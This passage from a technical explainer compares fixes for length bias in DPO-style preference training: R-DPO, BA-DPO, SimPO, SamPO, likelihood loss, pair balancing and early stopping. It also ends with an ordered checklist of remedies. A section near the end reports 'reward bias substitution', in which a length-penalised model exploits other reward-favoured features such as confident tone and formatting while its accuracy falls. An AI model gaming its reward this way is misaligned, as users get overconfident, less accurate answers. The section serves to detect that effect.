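where $p$ is the share of such pairs that the longer response wins. This is a ceiling more than a target, since some longer responses win because they are better. It also means that no single $\alpha$ suits every dataset. Park and colleagues used 0.01 for the HH dialogues but 0.05 or more for the Reddit summaries, which are much shorter.

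R-DPO takes hardly any extra computation, but it can lower response quality. In Park and colleagues' tests, it raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found a larger drop when they trained from an SFT model, where R-DPO won 28.72% of Arena-Hard comparisons and DPO won 38.54%. When they started from the more thoroughly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, R-DPO and DPO were about equal (54.98% and 53.98%).

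### How R-DPO can overshoot

The BA-DPO experiments show both a mild and a severe overcorrection. They measure how often a model's implicit reward picks the response that human annotators preferred in held-out pairs. These are results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with a single run for each R-DPO setting:

| Training | Mean tokens | Accuracy, similar lengths (%) | Accuracy, clearly different lengths (%) |
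|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 295 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 52.1 | 64.0 |
| BA-DPO | 339 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha$ = 0.005 | 310 | 51.7 | 46.9 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha$ = 0.02 | 138 | 46.7 | 28.7 |

When the lengths clearly differ, always picking the longer response would score about 73%, and always picking the shorter one about 27%. With the stronger penalty, the model's reward is therefore little more than a preference for the shorter response. That model's answers are less than half as long as the SFT model's and got lower scores from the reward model used to evaluate them. The reward model tends to score longer answers higher, so the lower scores don't prove that needed content was missing, but they are a good reason to read the answers.

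In the main experiments, the weaker penalty removed 77% to 89% of DPO's added length, but accuracy on pairs of clearly different lengths was about 4 points lower than on the other pairs at both model sizes. *BA-DPO* interprets this gap, which you would miss if you only measured length, as a reversed bias in which the model now prefers the shorter response. The reversal is mild. If the 46.9% in the table came from length alone, the model would prefer the shorter response in about 57% of these pairs.

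On pairs of similar length, standard DPO's accuracy is 52.1%, barely above chance, so this small model seems to have learned little from the annotators except that they liked long responses. Removing the length bias can't reveal other preferences that the model never learned.

A positive $\alpha$ is the wrong remedy for a model that already writes too little. A negative $\alpha$ would favour longer responses by the same formula, but Park and colleagues tested only length penalties.

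### Estimating the length bias during training

BA-DPO replaces R-DPO's fixed penalty per token with a parameter $\theta$ that is learned along with the model. If one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, BA-DPO adds $\theta$ to the margin when the longer response is chosen and subtracts it when the shorter one is.

BA-DPO's adjustment doesn't grow with the length difference. With $\theta$ = 0.8, a pair with a much longer rejected response has a starting weight of 0.69, whether the difference is 200 tokens or 600. In R-DPO with $\alpha$ = 0.005, the weight would rise from 0.73 at 200 tokens to 0.95 at 600. A few pairs with extreme lengths therefore can't dominate BA-DPO training the way they can in R-DPO.

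BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the added length, less than R-DPO did, and brought the accuracies on the two groups of pairs close together. But these results don't show whether it removed the right amount. *BA-DPO* proves that we can't tell from the labels whether annotators share a bias towards length or longer responses really are better, so someone has to decide how much length is worth. The method also needs a separate, much higher learning rate for $\theta$, because otherwise $\theta$ hardly moves.

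### Averaging over tokens and sampling equal numbers

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues that averages log-probabilities and needs no reference model, uses this loss:

$$
L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)
$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is how much the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

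"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" mainly argues that DPO's reward doesn't match how the model generates text. DPO can give the chosen response the higher reward even when the trained model still finds the rejected one likelier per token. In the paper's experiments, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs after DPO. SimPO trains the average log-probability directly.

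SimPO has no reference model, which saves memory but removes a safeguard. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1, the chosen response reaches the target margin when its average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. For two 200-token responses, that is a gap of 100 in total log-probability. In DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1, a gap of 10 between the log-ratios is enough for a margin of 1. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO models stay close to the starting model in practice, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of language models. The loss doesn't ensure this, and SimPO's answers of about 15 tokens on HH are a reason for caution.

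Length-normalized DPO averages the log-ratios instead, so its margin is $\beta(m_w - m_l)$, where $m_w$ and $m_l$ are again the per-token averages. Lu and colleagues multiply this margin by the average length of the two responses, $\bar{T}$, to restore the scale of ordinary DPO. The result, $\beta\bar{T}(m_w - m_l)$, is the DPO margin without the term that depends on the length difference.

Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because averaging evens out the differences between tokens. Their method, SamPO, samples $T_m$ tokens from each response, where $T_m$ is the length of the shorter one, so it uses every token of the shorter response. The margin is on average $\beta T_m(m_w - m_l)$. In the earlier example with log-ratios of −0.01 and −0.03 per token, the DPO margin was 0.5 or 0.1, depending on which response was longer. The scaled average gives 0.3 either way, and SamPO gives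 about 0.2.

Both approaches can still favour brevity. Averaging gives each token of a 10-token response 20 times the weight of a token in a 200-token response. A few preference pairs with very short chosen responses, such as refusals, can then strongly affect how the model begins and ends its answers. Developers who use averaging should check these pairs first.

When two responses differ greatly in length, SamPO discards most of the longer one's tokens, usually including its end token. If a 20-token chosen response is paired with a 400-token rejected one, the chosen response's end token always counts, but the rejected one's has only a 5% chance of being kept. Training on such a pair therefore mostly raises the probability of stopping, or lowers it if the long response is the chosen one. This may help explain why SamPO made answers even longer than DPO did on MultiPref, where long responses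 usually win, but no experiment has isolated the effect. LD-DPO is gentler because it only reduces the weight of the extra tokens, though these include the longer response's end token.

### Why results on length normalization disagree

Meng and colleagues call length normalization crucial to SimPO, because without it the model wrote longer but worse answers. Huang and colleagues found that it mostly hurt their own method, AttentionPO. They trained all of these models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

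| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| SimPO | 56.79 | 47.73 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| AttentionPO, length-normalized | 62.00 | 55.69 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

The 7.5-point drop on Arena-Hard is more than twice its sampling error. The changes on AlpacaEval are small and go in opposite directions, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions. So normalization did hurt, but the clear evidence comes from one benchmark of technical queries.

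Huang and colleagues also raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 for the normalized version. For a training response of average length, about 360 tokens, this works out to 0.0056 per token, close to the original value. The value per token is eight times the original for a 50-token response and less than half the original for a 1,000-token response. Normalization therefore moved influence from long responses to short ones. This could matter on Arena-Hard, where a good answer often needs several hundred tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token rather than the total reward.

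A difference between the objectives can reconcile the two findings. SimPO uses the model's own log-probabilities, which are always negative, so their sum falls as a response gets longer. At an average of −0.8 per token, a 200-token response totals −160 and a 100-token response −80. Without averaging, a longer chosen response would start with a much lower total than a shorter rejected one, and training would have to inflate its probability to make up the difference. AttentionPO, like DPO, uses log-ratios to a reference model. These are all zero at the start of training, whatever the response's length, so there is much less for normalization to correct.

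The starting model and data can't explain the difference on their own, because SimPO, which also averages over tokens, reached 54.94% on Arena-Hard from the same starting model and the same kind of pairs. But the data do affect how much normalization can help. In the pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen responses averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, so the pairs didn't generally favor longer responses and normalization had no such bias to correct. In the pairs for the SFT model, the chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235.

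Length normalization is sensible for a loss without a reference model. It is experimental for ordinary DPO, so the developer should compare it with an unnormalized run on tasks that need long answers.

### Adding a likelihood loss on chosen responses

If chosen responses have lost probability during DPO, a direct remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$
L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)
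$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the new term. In the earlier example, the chosen response became a million times less likely while the DPO loss fell to 0.00004. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the added term would have risen by 1.38, so the total loss would have gone up. The term also trains the model to keep writing until the point where the chosen response ends, and to produce the end token there.

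The likelihood loss trains the model partly to imitate the chosen responses, which may not be better than what it could write itself. Lu and colleagues found in their experiments that adding this loss to DPO raised the win rate on HH by 12 points but lowered it on the Reddit summaries by 15. The model also picks up the length of the chosen responses, and if these are mostly short refusals, it learns to refuse.

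Adding a likelihood term to the loss doesn't always control length. Zhang and colleagues' byte-level model wrote three times as much after DPO, even though its loss included a small likelihood term. CPO and RRHF, which also include such a term, produced longer answers on Arena-Hard than the SFT model did. But both methods also lack a reference model, so these results don't isolate the effect of the term.

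### Balancing the pairs

Developers can also select pairs so that length doesn't predict which response is preferred. They group the pairs by length difference and, within each group, randomly remove pairs with the more common outcome until the longer and shorter responses win equally often.

To make longer and shorter responses win equally often in MultiPref, a developer would have to remove about a quarter of the data. The responses differ clearly in length in 58.7% of the judgments, and the longer one wins 73% of those. Out of 100 judgments, the longer response therefore wins about 43 and the shorter one 16, so the developer would have to remove 27 of the 43. Giving each of the 43 a weight of 0.37 would have the same effect without discarding any.

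Balancing the preference data so that the longer response wins exactly half the pairs overcorrects if longer responses are often better. Taken at face value, *BA-DPO*'s estimates of the bias suggest letting the longer response win 54% to 57% of pairs, though the labels alone can't confirm those estimates.

Unlike R-DPO, balancing works whether the chosen responses are usually longer or shorter than the rejected ones. If they are usually shorter, the developer removes some of the pairs where the chosen response is shorter. This makes balancing the natural choice when a biased judge labelled the pairs, although relabelling them with better instructions would keep more data.

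### Raising beta and stopping early

Raising $\beta$ limits changes of length in both directions, but it also limits everything else the model could learn. In tests by Park and colleagues, models trained with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ matched the answer length of the unpenalized model with $\beta$ = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Still, raising $\beta$ is unlikely to make answers shorter than the SFT model's, since it keeps the trained model closer to the SFT model.

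Early stopping requires no further training if the developer has saved checkpoints, but it needs the right criterion. In Park and colleagues' DPO run on HH, choosing the checkpoint with the best win rate would not have prevented the verbosity, because the answers had already almost doubled in length by that checkpoint. For a model whose answers shrink, the developer should find the last checkpoint before the median length and accuracy fell, and check whether it still improves on the SFT model. If the length changed before the model learned anything useful, early stopping will not work.

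### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

A correction can also achieve the intended length but leave a worse model. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution". Features that a reward wrongly favours, such as length and a confident tone, are often correlated, so when a correction removes the reward for one, the model may exploit another.

In the reinforcement-learning experiment mentioned earlier, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with length penalties of different strengths, four times each. Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest one had these effects:

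| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident, and that reward models score such answers higher. That fits the rise in confidence, but the rise is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have led the model to leave out text that helped it recall the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

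Some evidence suggests that substitution happens in DPO too. In the BA-DPO run where R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens, 70% of answers had Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after standard DPO, even after adjustment for length. This was a single run with a small model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show how optimization changed a model. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. Every such test gives the same result in all four, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. Yet one optimized model improves cleanly, another improves but gains a new bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the last is overcorrected. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a test of this kind. Developers therefore need to generate new answers with the trained model and measure features besides length. Lamparth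 and colleagues recommend measuring at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with two different reference models.

The 2025 report on the Ling language models describes length regularization that shortened answers without improving performance. This is worthwhile for saving time and money, but not for getting better answers.

### An order of remedies

It makes sense to start with the fixes that take the least effort and to change one thing at a time. The last step applies only to answers that are too long.

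1. Correct the template, the stop strings, the token cap and any swapped labels. Stop looking there if the answers are still too short with the SFT model's template and settings and a blind check supports the labels.
2. Try earlier checkpoints. Give up on this if none of them beats the SFT model while keeping its accuracy and a reasonable median length.
3. Remove the suspect pairs or balance the pairs by length, then retrain. Abandon this if removing the same number of random pairs has the same effect.
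4. If the end token has become too likely in the middle of responses, leave end tokens out of the loss. Stop if the median length doesn't recover, or if the mean rises only because more answers reach the cap.
5. If chosen responses have lost a lot of probability, add the likelihood loss. Stop if they regain it and the answers stay short, or if the win rate or accuracy falls clearly below that of standard DPO.
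6. If rejected responses are much longer than chosen ones, try SamPO or LD-DPO. Stop if the required facts and steps are still missing from the answers.
7. Raise $\beta$. Stop when the model is no longer better than the SFT model.
8. If answers are too long, try BA-DPO or R-DPO with a small $\alpha$. Stop if the answers lose needed content, if the implicit reward begins to favour the shorter response in held-out pairs, or if accuracy on open-ended questions falls.
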